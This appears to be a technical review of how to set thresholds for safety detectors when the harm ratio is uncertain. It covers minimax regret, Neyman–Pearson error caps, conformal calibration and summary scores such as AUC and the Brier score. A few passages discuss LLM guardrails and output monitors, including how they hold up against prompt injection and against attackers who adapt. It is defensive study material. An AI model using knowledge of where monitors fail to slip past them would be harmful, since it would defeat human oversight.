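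If an operating point's loss hardly varies with the cost ratio, misjudging the ratio does little harm, and the paper recommends such points when uncertainty is high. In one of its examples, a decision tree for spam, the estimated cost ratio c was 0.15. At that value, score-driven thresholds had a loss of about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for train-optimal ones. If the true c was 0.4, the score-driven loss rose above 0.3 and the train-optimal loss fell slightly. The test set had only about 46 messages, so the example shows how misjudging c can change which method does better, but it is weak evidence about the methods in general.

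It is doubtful how far the rankings carry over to safety detectors. Averaging evenly over c gives only about 1% of the weight to harm ratios above 100 and half of it to ratios below 1, where a false alarm is the worse error. For severe harms, the noise model also produces estimates that mostly understate the harm ratio. If the true λ is 99 and γ is 16, the mildest noise in the experiments, the estimates of c average 0.064 when the truth is 0.01. And because the two costs always have the same sum, the unit of cost is close to one missed harm whenever λ is large. Of the three points, A has the flattest cost line in that unit, but C has the flattest when cost is measured in false alarms.

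### When the detector's probabilities are wrong too

Elkan's rule assumes calibrated scores, but real detectors are at best roughly calibrated. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) uses minimax regret to choose a threshold for a detector whose probabilities may be wrong. In its main setting, the decision maker knows the value of each outcome but not the probability of the event, which is the reverse of the setting above.

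Deciding whether to block a request is like deciding whether to remove a tumour or watch it. Under observation, a healthy patient has a welfare of 1 and an ill patient has a welfare of 0. After surgery, both have a welfare of U. A needless operation lowers welfare by 1 − U and a missed illness lowers it by U, so the ratio of the second harm to the first is U/(1 − U), and surgery is right when the probability of illness exceeds 1 − U.

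Without any data, the clinician may know only that the probability lies between two bounds. The regret from watching is greatest at the upper bound, and the regret from operating is greatest at the lower bound. Under minimax regret, the clinician therefore operates when the midpoint of the bounds exceeds the threshold. The same rule becomes drastic for a detector when information is scarce. If a request's probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1, the midpoint is one half, and the detector blocks everything as soon as λ exceeds 1. If the operator can establish that at most 1% of such requests are harmful, the midpoint falls to 0.5%, and the detector blocks them only when λ is above 199.

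With data, the clinician estimates probabilities and compares them with a threshold. Dominitz and Manski define regret as the chance of a wrong decision times the welfare it loses, and they look for the largest regret over all possible patterns of illness. If the probabilities are right and the threshold is 1 − U, the regret is zero with unlimited data, whatever U is. One team can then publish the probabilities and another can set the threshold. If the probabilities are right but the threshold is wrong, the worst regret per item is the distance between that threshold and the correct one. Suppose a service blocks at 0.02 when λ is 499 and the threshold should be 0.002. In the worst case, where every item sits right at 0.02, it loses as much per item as nine false alarms would.

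A simulation of four equally common groups of patients tested the effect of faulty probabilities. The search covered 194,481 patterns of illness and 6,561 combinations of thresholds for each prediction method. The table gives the worst regret with unlimited data. In the "equal stakes" columns, U is 0.5 for everyone. In the "unequal stakes" columns, it is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the four groups, which corresponds to harm ratios from 1/9 to 9.

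| Prediction method | Equal stakes, standard threshold | Equal stakes, best thresholds | Unequal stakes, best single threshold | Unequal stakes, standard threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability for each group | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| One average probability for all | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Linear model | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Logit model | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
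| Yes-or-no classifier with fewest errors | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| No data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The unequal-stakes results are most relevant to safety detectors, which often apply one threshold to harms of very different severity. With a single threshold, every method, even the one with perfectly correct probabilities, did worse than ignoring the data and choosing by the stakes alone. Giving each group its own threshold brought the method with correct probabilities back to zero.

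The results also show why Dominitz and Manski object to choosing a prediction method first and a threshold afterwards. For the linear and logit models, the textbook threshold of 0.5 was not the best one even with equal stakes. When they assumed that illness becomes more likely from the first group to the last, 0.5 did as well as any other threshold for those two models. Predicting the same average probability for everyone ignores differences between groups, so the thresholds have to account for them. Under the same assumption, this method had a worst regret of 0.25 at the textbook threshold, compared with 0.08 when the thresholds varied by group (0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2).

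Using small samples changed the results little. With ten observations per group, the correct method's worst regret was 0.04 under equal stakes. Under unequal stakes with a single threshold, its worst regret fell from 0.28 to 0.18 because random errors sometimes moved a prediction to the correct side of a bad threshold.

Dominitz and Manski found little sign that practice follows this reasoning. Software often uses a threshold of 0.5 by convention. American guidelines on preventing breast cancer recommend some form of treatment once a woman's five-year risk exceeds 0.017, and they found no rationale for that figure in the documentation. By Elkan's rule, a threshold of 0.017 implies that one missed cancer is as harmful as about 58 needless treatments, whatever the woman's age or health.

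They also reject ROC curves as a guide to thresholds. The two error rates are calculated among people already known to be ill or healthy, while the clinician needs the probability of illness given what can be observed. This objection is too strong when a single threshold applies to all traffic. The choice among A, B and C then requires only the expected cost, which the two error rates and the prevalence together determine. The objection does hold where the stakes differ between groups, because pooled rates don't show which group the misses fall in.

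The worst cases in these simulations include patterns of illness that few clinicians would consider plausible, so the ranking of the regrets matters more than their size. The paper also almost always treats the stakes as known. For unknown stakes, it proposes adding an estimate of U to the estimated probability and comparing the sum with a threshold, but it reports no results. We still don't know how much an uncertain harm ratio and a miscalibrated detector worsen each other's effects.

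### The case for and against worst-case rules

Minimax rules are attractive mainly because nobody has to defend a prior. Anderson and Zachary note that this appeals to public bodies, whose decisions can make or cost a company a lot of money and must not look like favouritism. Minimax rules have a similar appeal for an AI developer that has to justify its threshold to regulators and customers, because a range is easier to explain than a distribution and anyone can check the arithmetic.

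A main objection to minimax regret is that it moves the arbitrariness into the choice of scenarios. In a problem with one quantity to choose, two scenarios determine the minimax regret answer under fairly general conditions, and the others have no effect. In 2015 the operator of Britain's electricity system used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered five main scenarios and 14 variants, but two extreme variants alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts voiced concern about how extreme those two scenarios were.

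The two ends of the range for λ determine the choice of threshold. The table shows how this choice depends on the upper end, for values up to 100,000, with the lower end fixed at 10 and losses measured in false alarms.

| Rule | Chooses A if the upper end is | Chooses B if it is | Chooses C if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, log-uniform prior | below about 200 | about 200 to 5,000 | above about 5,000 |
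| Minimax cost | below 62.5 | 62.5 to 800 | above 800 |
| Minimax regret | below 115 | 115 to 1,716 | above 1,716 |
| Competitive ratio | below 918 | above 918 | never |

An upper end of 1,500 is close to the point where minimax regret switches to C. An operator who chose 1,750 instead would accept five times as many false alarms, and few people could justify 1,500 over 1,750. A prior reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, because the mean of a log-uniform prior also rises with the upper end. The ratio rule depends heavily on the lower end but hardly at all on the upper end once that passes 918.

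A second weakness of minimax regret, which Anderson and Zachary examine at length, is that adding an option can change which of the existing options the rule picks, even if it rejects the new one. Suppose the operator tests one more point, F, with 13,500 false alarms and 2 misses a day. At λ = 1,500, F's weighted harm is 16,500, less than that of any other option, which raises B's worst regret from 7,000 to 9,500. C's worst regret is still 9,160, because it occurs at λ = 10, where F does not lower the minimum harm. F's own worst regret is 12,620. The rule therefore switches from B to C because F was added, although it rejects F. A vendor who wanted to sell C could cause this switch by also offering F.

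One reply is that if F is available, B does give up more at high values of λ than the operator had thought. On this view, the operator should compute regret against every setting the service could use, which leaves less room for manipulation. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one, which makes extreme options less influential. With these figures, an operator using median regret would choose B with or without F.

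This dispute reflects a disagreement about what rational choice requires. Leonard Savage and others showed that anyone who follows certain plausible axioms behaves as though maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. Minimax regret breaks at least one of those axioms, which says that rejected options shouldn't affect the choice among the others. Jörg Stoye later derived minimax regret from eight axioms, with weaker conditions on rejected options. An operator who finds both sets of axioms reasonable therefore can't use them to choose between the two rules.

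As a compromise between a full prior and none, Anderson and Zachary propose taking the worst case over the probability distributions consistent with whatever the planner is willing to assert. This works especially well for thresholds because, when harm is measured in false alarms, a threshold's expected harm depends only on the mean of λ. Suppose the operator keeps the range from 10 to 1,500 and asserts that the chance that λ is below 125 is at most one half and the chance that it is above 500 is at most one quarter. The mean is then at least 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 125 = 67.5 and at most 0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 1,500 = 750. Both values lie between the break-even ratios of 62.5 and 800, so B has the lowest expected harm under every prior consistent with the operator's assertions.

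## Fixing an error rate instead of a harm ratio

An operator who can't defend even a range for λ can cap one of the two error rates and minimize the other within that limit. In the running example, a company might decide to block at most 0.2% of harmless requests, a cap called a *false-alarm budget*. Of the points A, B and C, B catches the most harm within this budget, so the company would choose it without needing a value for λ.

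Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for hypothesis tests. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) applies their main result to jailbreaks. A request's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing it among harmful requests divided by the probability of seeing it among harmless ones. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the test that flags every request whose likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed number η misses the fewest harmful requests. The operator picks the η that brings the false-alarm rate up to the allowed limit.

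Minimising expected cost gives a rule of the same form, which flags a request when its likelihood ratio is at least (1 − π)/(λπ). The two approaches therefore use the same ROC curve and differ only in how they choose a point on it.

In practice, nobody can calculate the true likelihood ratio of a paragraph of text. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) instead take the scores of any existing detector and choose only the threshold. Choosing it is a sampling problem, because the operator sees the false-alarm rate in a sample but wants to cap it on future traffic.

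### Two ways to set the threshold from a sample

Lowering the threshold until the share of flagged items in a harmless sample reaches the cap often leaves the true false-alarm rate above the cap. Tong and colleagues tried this with a 5% cap on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 items each, and the true rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation did no better. Both methods set the estimated rate at the cap, so chance puts the true rate above it about half the time.

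The *conformal* method makes a small correction.

1. Score K harmless items that played no part in training the detector.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉-th score, where α is the cap and the brackets mean rounding up. Flag whatever scores above it.

*In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (Capuccini and Pai, 2026) uses this method to detect drunk riders from a scooter's motion sensors and gives a short proof of its error bound. If the next harmless item comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the combined order. The score therefore exceeds the threshold with probability (K + 1 − ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉)/(K + 1), which is at most α.

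For a 0.1% cap and 999 items, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and the next harmless item has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher. With fewer than 999 items, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list. Capuccini and Pai had as few as 43 sober rides to calibrate on, so the tightest cap they could set was 1/44, or 2.3%.

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one sample, and it may be unlucky. With 999 items and a 0.1% cap, the true false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 14% chance of exceeding 0.2%.

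The *umbrella algorithm* of Tong and colleagues limits the chance of an unlucky sample to a tolerance δ, such as 5%. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. A threshold at the k-th of n sorted scores breaks the cap only if it is below q, which requires at least k of the n items to score below q. Each item does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the cap is at most

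v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n.

The algorithm takes the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. Even the strictest choice, k = n, has v(n) = (1 − α)^n, so no threshold qualifies unless

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

A 5% cap at 95% confidence needs 59 harmless items, and a 0.1% cap needs 2,995. (The paper also lists 45 items for a 10% cap at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% cap at 90%. By its own formula, these two figures are the wrong way round.)

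The table compares the two methods for a 0.1% cap, with 95% confidence for the umbrella algorithm.

| Harmless items in sample | Conformal: sample items above threshold | Conformal: average true rate | Conformal: chance of exceeding the cap | Umbrella: sample items above threshold | Umbrella: average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | 0.100% | 37% | no valid threshold | – |
| 2,995 | 1 | 0.067% | 20% | 0 | 0.033% |
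| 10,000 | 9 | 0.100% | 46% | 4 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 0.100% | 49% | 83 | 0.084% |

At the minimum sample size, the umbrella threshold uses only a third of the budget on average, so it misses more harm. A larger sample recovers most of the unused budget. With the conformal method, a larger sample makes breaches smaller but not less likely.

Both methods assume that future harmless items resemble the sample, which is often false. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector, with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on curated prompts, had a rate of 12% to 27% on real users' prompts. The umbrella algorithm also requires the items to be independent, which messages from the same conversation are not.

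False alarms become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If each harmless message has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 50 harmless messages has an almost 5% chance of at least one. Capuccini and Pai solve the equivalent problem for scooter rides by recording the highest running score in each sober ride and setting the threshold from those peaks. At the 2.3% cap, their detector flagged one of 45 sober rides, 91% of rides at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% and 50% of those at 0.05%. A simpler version, which compared each ten-second window with an uncalibrated threshold, flagged 11% of the sober rides. These rates are rough because there were only 45 sober rides.

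A strict budget also requires finely graded scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and scores 99.8% of items at almost exactly 0 or 1. With a 1% false-alarm budget, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, because it gave hardly any scores in between at which to set a threshold.

### Which error rate to cap

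Harmless traffic is plentiful, so a cap on the false-alarm rate is easy to set and check. The invented service receives 999,900 harmless items a day, over 300 times the umbrella algorithm's minimum for a 0.1% cap. The operator can also set the threshold without labels. If it flags the top 1,000 of a day's million items, at most 100 of them are harmful, so the false-alarm rate is between 0.09% and 0.1%. Harmful items in the sample can only raise the threshold, which lowers the false-alarm rate but causes more misses. This method works well as long as the prevalence is far below the cap.

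A cap on misses addresses the error that most worries a safety team, and the mathematics is the same with the classes swapped. But it requires at least 59 harmful examples for a 5% cap at 95% confidence, 299 for a 1% cap and 2,995 for a 0.1% cap. These examples also have to represent future attacks. Past incidents are a biased source, because a company mostly learns of the attacks its detector caught. For a new kind of misuse, there may be no examples.

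Tong and colleagues faced this shortage of cases in data on state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. Their algorithm holds out half of those 60 cases to set the threshold. With only 30 cases, it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence, however good the model is.

Fire and smoke detectors show how capping the miss rate affects false alarms when labelled examples are plentiful. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two public detectors on 4,306 labelled images, using the fire and smoke images in a random half to set conformal thresholds and repeating the split 200 times. At a conventional threshold of 0.5, with the simplest way of scoring an image, one detector missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. The conformal thresholds kept the average miss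 rate at or below every target. A 5% cap led to false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke, depending on the detector and the scoring rule, and a 1% cap led to false alarms on 6.7% to 21.9%. False alarms rise steeply under the tighter cap because the detectors detected nothing in some fire images, even at the lowest confidence level recorded.

The 5% cap held for the images as a whole but not for every type. Both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without flames, but a smaller share of the easier ones. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the smoke misses may matter most. A safety detector could likewise meet a miss cap overall while letting through most attacks of one rare and severe kind. To prevent this, the operator would need a separate cap for each kind of attack and enough examples of each to measure its miss rate.

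### Caps for guardrails and monitors

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor an answer or conversation as it unfolds and raise an alarm the first time its safety score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on whole sequences, so the cap covers a false alarm at any step. They found that control at high probability gives a stronger guarantee than control on average but catches somewhat less.

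Both versions kept false alarms within the cap on two datasets of harmful exchanges. On one dataset, they used a detector trained for it and caught nearly all the harm. On the other, which contained conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, they used a general-purpose detector and caught less than 80%. A cap on false alarms does not guarantee any limit on misses. Schirmer and colleagues knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a miss rate. They also tested a cap on misses, though only for errors in mathematical answers. The cap held, but strict caps caused many false alarms.

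Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust. A company can prompt a general-purpose language model to answer "block" or "allow", and many hosted models don't provide the probabilities behind the answer. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) therefore choose among prompts. Their simpler method writes 20 candidate prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on each one's miss rate. It then discards those whose bound exceeds the cap and keeps the remaining prompt that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

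Testing 20 candidate prompts makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each must pass a stricter test. Showing with 90% confidence that a single prompt misses at most 10% of attacks takes 22 test attacks with no misses. With 20 candidates, it takes 51 attacks per prompt, or 528 if the limit is 1%.

The simpler method found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 tests on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. A second method, which rewrites prompts in response to their certified risk, found one in all 12. But it could block more harmless inputs than the cap required. In one test with a 10% cap, its prompt missed 2% of attacks and blocked 42% of harmless inputs, while the simpler method's missed 6% and blocked 16%. The caps in these experiments, from 10% to 30%, are far too loose for severe harms. Jawad and colleagues warn that the certificate can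 fail if the mix of attacks changes and doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

The effect of a cap also depends on what it is a percentage of. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal control for software agents that operate a phone, and caps the share of proposed actions that are harmful and that the agent carries out. This share is the miss rate multiplied by the prevalence. If 0.01% of actions are harmful, as in the invented service, a detector that blocks nothing meets a 1% cap. *CORA* says the 1% setting means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions. If the detector holds back half of them, up to 2% of those carried out could be harmful.

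### Caps that no threshold can meet

An operator can always meet a cap on false alarms by flagging nothing, or a cap on misses by flagging everything. Meeting both caps at once may be impossible. For example, none of the points A, B and C keeps false alarms to 0.2% and misses to 10%.

In *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) estimate how much a treatment would help each patient, treat those above a threshold, and require that at most 10% of the treated patients fail to benefit. Among the thresholds that meet this cap, they would choose the one that reaches the most patients who do benefit. In simulated trials, no threshold met the cap. Even when the treatment's effect varied strongly between patients, the lowest attainable share of treated patients who failed to benefit was around 40%. In data on 1,578 patients from the HIV trial ACTG 175,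 that share was between 32% and 34% at every threshold.

Xi and colleagues attribute this to the data and the constraint, not to the learning algorithm. If the scores hardly separate the patients who benefit from those who don't, moving the threshold changes how many patients are treated but not the share of treated patients who benefit.

Their measure of harm is probably another cause. Nobody can observe whether a given patient benefited, so they use a stand-in calculated from the patient's outcome. In the HIV trial, the formula counts patients as harmed if they got the combination therapy and had a medical event, or got the older drug and had none. The share of patients counted as harmed could fall below 10% only if the therapy worked almost perfectly, so even a therapy that helped everyone a little might not have met the cap.

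The corresponding cap for a safety detector would allow at most 10% of flagged items to be harmless. In the hypothetical service, detector A comes closest, but 89% of its flags are false alarms. When harm is this rare, a cap on the share of wrong flags rules out every useful threshold, including those with the lowest expected loss.

### The harm ratio behind a budget

A company that sets an error budget is still implicitly weighing missed attacks against blocked customers. With a 0.2% budget, it settles on B, which does the least weighted harm only if λ is between 62.5 and 800. The company is therefore acting as though λ were in that range. A 0.05% budget leads to A and implies a λ between 8.3 and 62.5, while a 1% budget leads to C and implies a λ between 800 and about 165,000.

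On a smooth ROC curve, the range of λ narrows to a single value, the one for which (1 − π)/(λπ) equals the slope of the curve at the chosen point. That slope equals η, the likelihood ratio at which the Neyman–Pearson test starts to flag. Likewise, if the operator mixes B and C to use up a budget of 0.5%, the mixture is optimal only if λ is exactly 800.

A cap on misses also implies a harm ratio. With one of Sandireddy's detectors and the simplest scoring rule, tightening the cap from 5% to 1% cut the miss rate by 3.9 percentage points and raised the false-alarm rate by 6.9 points. The tighter cap is worthwhile if the rate weight is at least 1.8. If one image in 10,000 showed a fire, a missed fire would have to be at least as bad as about 18,000 false alarms. That ratio may well be right, but someone who picks 1% because it is a round number hasn't considered whether it is.

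People who cap one error rate usually look at the other too. For the mass-killing data, Tong and colleagues suggest a 20% cap on missed killings if political scientists want a false-alarm rate of no more than 40%. Anyone who accepts that pair of rates and rejects another has implicitly weighed the two errors against each other.

The harm ratio implied by a fixed budget also changes when the detector or the traffic changes. Suppose the service buys a better detector, which misses 10 harmful items a day at 500 false alarms and 8 at 2,000. Using the whole 0.2% budget now means accepting 1,500 extra false alarms to prevent 2 misses, which is justified only if λ is at least 750. An operator who believes λ is 200 should cut the budget to 0.05%. In an attack wave, the fixed budget allows too few false alarms. With 1,000 harmful items a day instead of 100, the break-even ratio between B and C falls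 from 800 to about 80, so the same operator should switch to C, but the budget keeps the service at B.

Budgets still have practical advantages. People can agree on one without agreeing on λ, if their estimates fall between the same two break-even ratios. A budget is also easy to audit, because a detector with a 0.2% false-positive rate should flag about 200 of 100,000 sampled harmless requests, give or take 30. Counting requests can't confirm a harm ratio. A company can also keep to a budget, such as Anthropic's 0.1% for refusals, without estimating prevalence every week. Whether keeping the budget fixed is an advantage depends on how much the traffic changes.

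Some budgets come from a physical limit rather than a judgement about harm. If reviewers can read only 2,100 flags a day, the service can't run C, whatever λ is. The operator can then use the implied ratio to judge whether the limit is worth raising. If the operator puts λ at 5,000, moving to C would prevent 10 misses a day, which are as harmful as 50,000 false alarms, and would add 8,000 false alarms. Hiring more reviewers would therefore be worthwhile unless they cost more than avoiding the harm of 42,000 false alarms a day is worth.

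An operator can keep these advantages by publishing the implied range of λ next to the budget and recalculating it whenever the detector or the prevalence changes. An operator can cap false alarms without any harmful examples, but needs them to calculate the harm ratio that the resulting threshold implies, because the slope of the ROC curve depends on how many misses each step prevents.

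## Comparing detectors over a range of harm ratios

An operator choosing between detectors has to compare them across many possible thresholds. Most people do this with a single summary score, such as accuracy or the area under the ROC curve. These scores average the harm from errors over some distribution of harm ratios. A detector can have the best average score and still suit an operator badly, because most of the average may come from harm ratios that the operator has ruled out.

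### What the usual scores assume about costs

Flores and colleagues put the common scores into one framework, using the cost proportion c = 1/(1 + λ). With a false alarm costing c and a miss costing 1 − c, the expected cost per item is

cost(c) = (1 − π) · c · (false-alarm rate) + π · (1 − c) · (miss rate).

They assume that the operator follows Elkan's rule and sets the threshold at c, so both error rates change with c.

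Accuracy uses only c = 0.5 (λ = 1). The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between an item's score and the truth (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and it gives every value of c the same weight. A harmful item with score s gets through whenever c is above s, with a loss of 1 − c. Adding up this loss over all c from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2. A harmless item with score s causes a false alarm whenever c is at or below s, with a loss of c, which adds up to s²/2. Both totals are half the item's squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over c from 0 to 1.

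The Brier score weights all values of c equally, which puts most of its weight on low harm ratios. Values of λ below 10 correspond to values of c above 1/11, so they get 91% of the weight. In the invented service with 100 harmful items in a million, flagging nothing does the least total harm when λ is below 8.3. About 89% of the weight therefore falls on harm ratios at which the operator should run none of the available detectors. Two detectors that both flag nothing at those ratios tie there, so they can differ only on the other 11% of the weight. But a detector that gives high scores to a few harmless items incurs a large loss at ratios that don't concern the operator.

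*Log loss* is −ln(s) for a harmful item with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one. It adds up the same losses as the Brier score but weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)), which gives each tenfold step in λ equal weight, so harm ratios from 100 to 1,000 count as much as those from 1 to 10. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A harmful item scored at 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, compared with 0.7 for one scored at 0.5, while the squared errors are 1 and 0.25. A single harmful item with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite.

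### Hand's objection to the area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. It requires no threshold and no estimate of costs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, acknowledges the appeal of a measure that needs no subjective input, but he argues that AUC has a serious deficiency. For a calibrated detector,

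AUC = 1 − (average of cost(c)) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the values of c in the average are the detector's own scores. Two detectors with different score distributions are therefore compared under different distributions of costs. Yet the harm from a missed attack doesn't depend on which detector missed it.

When harms are rare, AUC puts most of its weight on very high harm ratios. A calibrated detector in the invented service has an average score of 0.0001, so at most 10% of items can score 0.001 or more, and at least 90% of the weight falls on harm ratios of 999 and above. AUC also depends little on performance at the thresholds a service could realistically use. The operating points A, B and C all have false-alarm rates of 1% or less. That part of the ROC chart contributes at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector could catch no harmful items at those rates and still have an AUC of 0.99.

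Hand's alternative, the *H-measure*, uses one distribution of costs for every detector. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, write it as

H = 1 − ∫ u(c) · cost(c) dc / ∫ u(c) · maxcost(c) dc,

where u(c) is the chosen distribution and maxcost(c) is the cost of getting every item wrong. For users with no information about costs, Hand proposed the Beta(2, 2) distribution, u(c) = 6c(1 − c), which peaks at λ = 1. It puts only 2.3% of its weight on harm ratios above 10, so as a default it suits safety detectors even less than the Brier score does. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) revisits that default, and users can always supply their own distribution. Credit scoring has a related measure, the expected maximum profit, which averages money instead of abstract costs.

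Lombardo and colleagues prefer to average *weighted accuracy*, which is 1 minus Drummond and Holte's normalised cost. In their example, 20% of items are positive and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A classifier that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 80% but a weighted accuracy of about 30%. One that catches 15 of the 20 positives in every 100 items has an accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of about 71%. When the costs are uncertain, the H-measure divides one average by another, while Lombardo and colleagues divide first and then average. The two methods can rank detectors differently even with the same distribution of costs.

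Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended AUC against Hand's criticism in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later extended the defence. They argue that the expected loss depends on how the operator sets thresholds as well as on the distribution of costs. If all values of c are equally likely and the operator uses the rate-driven method, which flags a share 1 − c of all items, the expected loss is a linear function of AUC and the cost distribution is the same for every detector.

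The example compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on one dataset. The last three rows give the expected losses when c is uniformly distributed.

| Measure | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Loss with the threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Loss with the threshold set at c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
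| Loss with a share 1 − c flagged | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks items well, but its scores are poor probabilities. It has the lowest loss in the table when the operator uses only its ranking, but a higher loss than the tree when the operator treats its scores as probabilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that which model is best depends on how the operator will set the threshold.

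This answers Hand's objection that AUC is incoherent, but it doesn't make AUC suitable for safety detectors, because the rate-driven method is unusable when harm is rare. Flores and colleagues think AUC is useful when the number of flags is limited but the limit isn't yet known, for example before a company has decided how many reviewers to hire.

If the limit is known, the operator can compare detectors without any harm ratio. Suppose reviewers read exactly K flags a day, P items are harmful and a detector catches T of them. It causes K − T false alarms and P − T misses, so its cost in false alarms is

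(K − T) + λ(P − T) = K + λP − (1 + λ)T.

Only T differs between detectors, so the detector that catches the most harmful items among its K flags has the lowest total harm at every λ, as long as all misses are equally harmful.

### Decision curves and bounded scores

Medical researchers often compare tests at particular thresholds by their *net benefit*. At a threshold t it is

net benefit = π · (hit rate) − (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) · t / (1 − t).

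Under Elkan's rule, t/(1 − t) equals 1/λ, so net benefit is the number of harmful items caught minus the number of false alarms divided by λ. If λ is 200, B catches 84 harmful items a day and causes 2,000 false alarms, which are as bad as 10 misses. Its net benefit is therefore 74 items a day, the same as if it caught 74 and raised no false alarms. The net benefit of A is 57.5 and that of C is 44.

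A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so a detector is better than flagging nothing wherever its curve is above zero. Net benefit equals π − cost(c)/(1 − c), so at each λ the detector with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost.

In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers used net benefit to criticise the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues repeated their simulation with a million samples. At a threshold of 5%, or λ = 19, a highly sensitive test had a net benefit of 0.17 and a highly specific one had 0.10. The specific test had the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 (lower is better).

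Flores and colleagues keep the Brier score but restrict it to the plausible range of c, from a to b. The operator first *clips* the scores, replacing any score below a with a and any score above b with b. The operator then clips the true labels, 0 and 1, in the same way and calculates

bounded Brier score = [Brier score of clipped scores − Brier score of clipped labels] / (b − a).

This equals twice the average cost when c is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific one 0.18, so the order now agrees with net benefit at 5%. The bounded log loss is the same calculation with log loss in place of the Brier score, divided by ln(λmax/λmin). (As printed, the theorem for the Brier version lacks the factor of two that appears in its own proof, and the log-loss version lacks a minus sign.)

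The choice between the two bounded scores matters when the range of harm ratios is wide. The table shows how each measure distributes its weight, using a range of 10 to 1,500 for the bounded scores.

| Measure | λ below 1 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 50% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| H-measure with Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Bounded Brier score | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
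| Bounded log loss | 0 | 0 | 46% | 54% |

The bounded Brier score still places most of its weight near the bottom of the range, so an operator who considers each tenfold step in λ equally plausible should use the bounded log loss instead.

Both bounded scores assume that the operator treats the detector's scores as probabilities. If the detector's scores are badly calibrated, part of the result comes from misplaced thresholds, and recalibrating the detector could remove that part. The bounded scores also work for detectors that answer only "yes" or "no", because the operator can treat those answers as probabilities of 1 and 0.

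Flores and colleagues tested the idea on breast cancer predictions, where authorities recommend preventive treatment above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. By Elkan's rule, these thresholds imply harm ratios of about 59, 49 and 32. The researchers compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had trained one XGBoost version with an internal threshold of 2%. Over all values of c, it had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but between 1.66% and 3% it had the best bounded score, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

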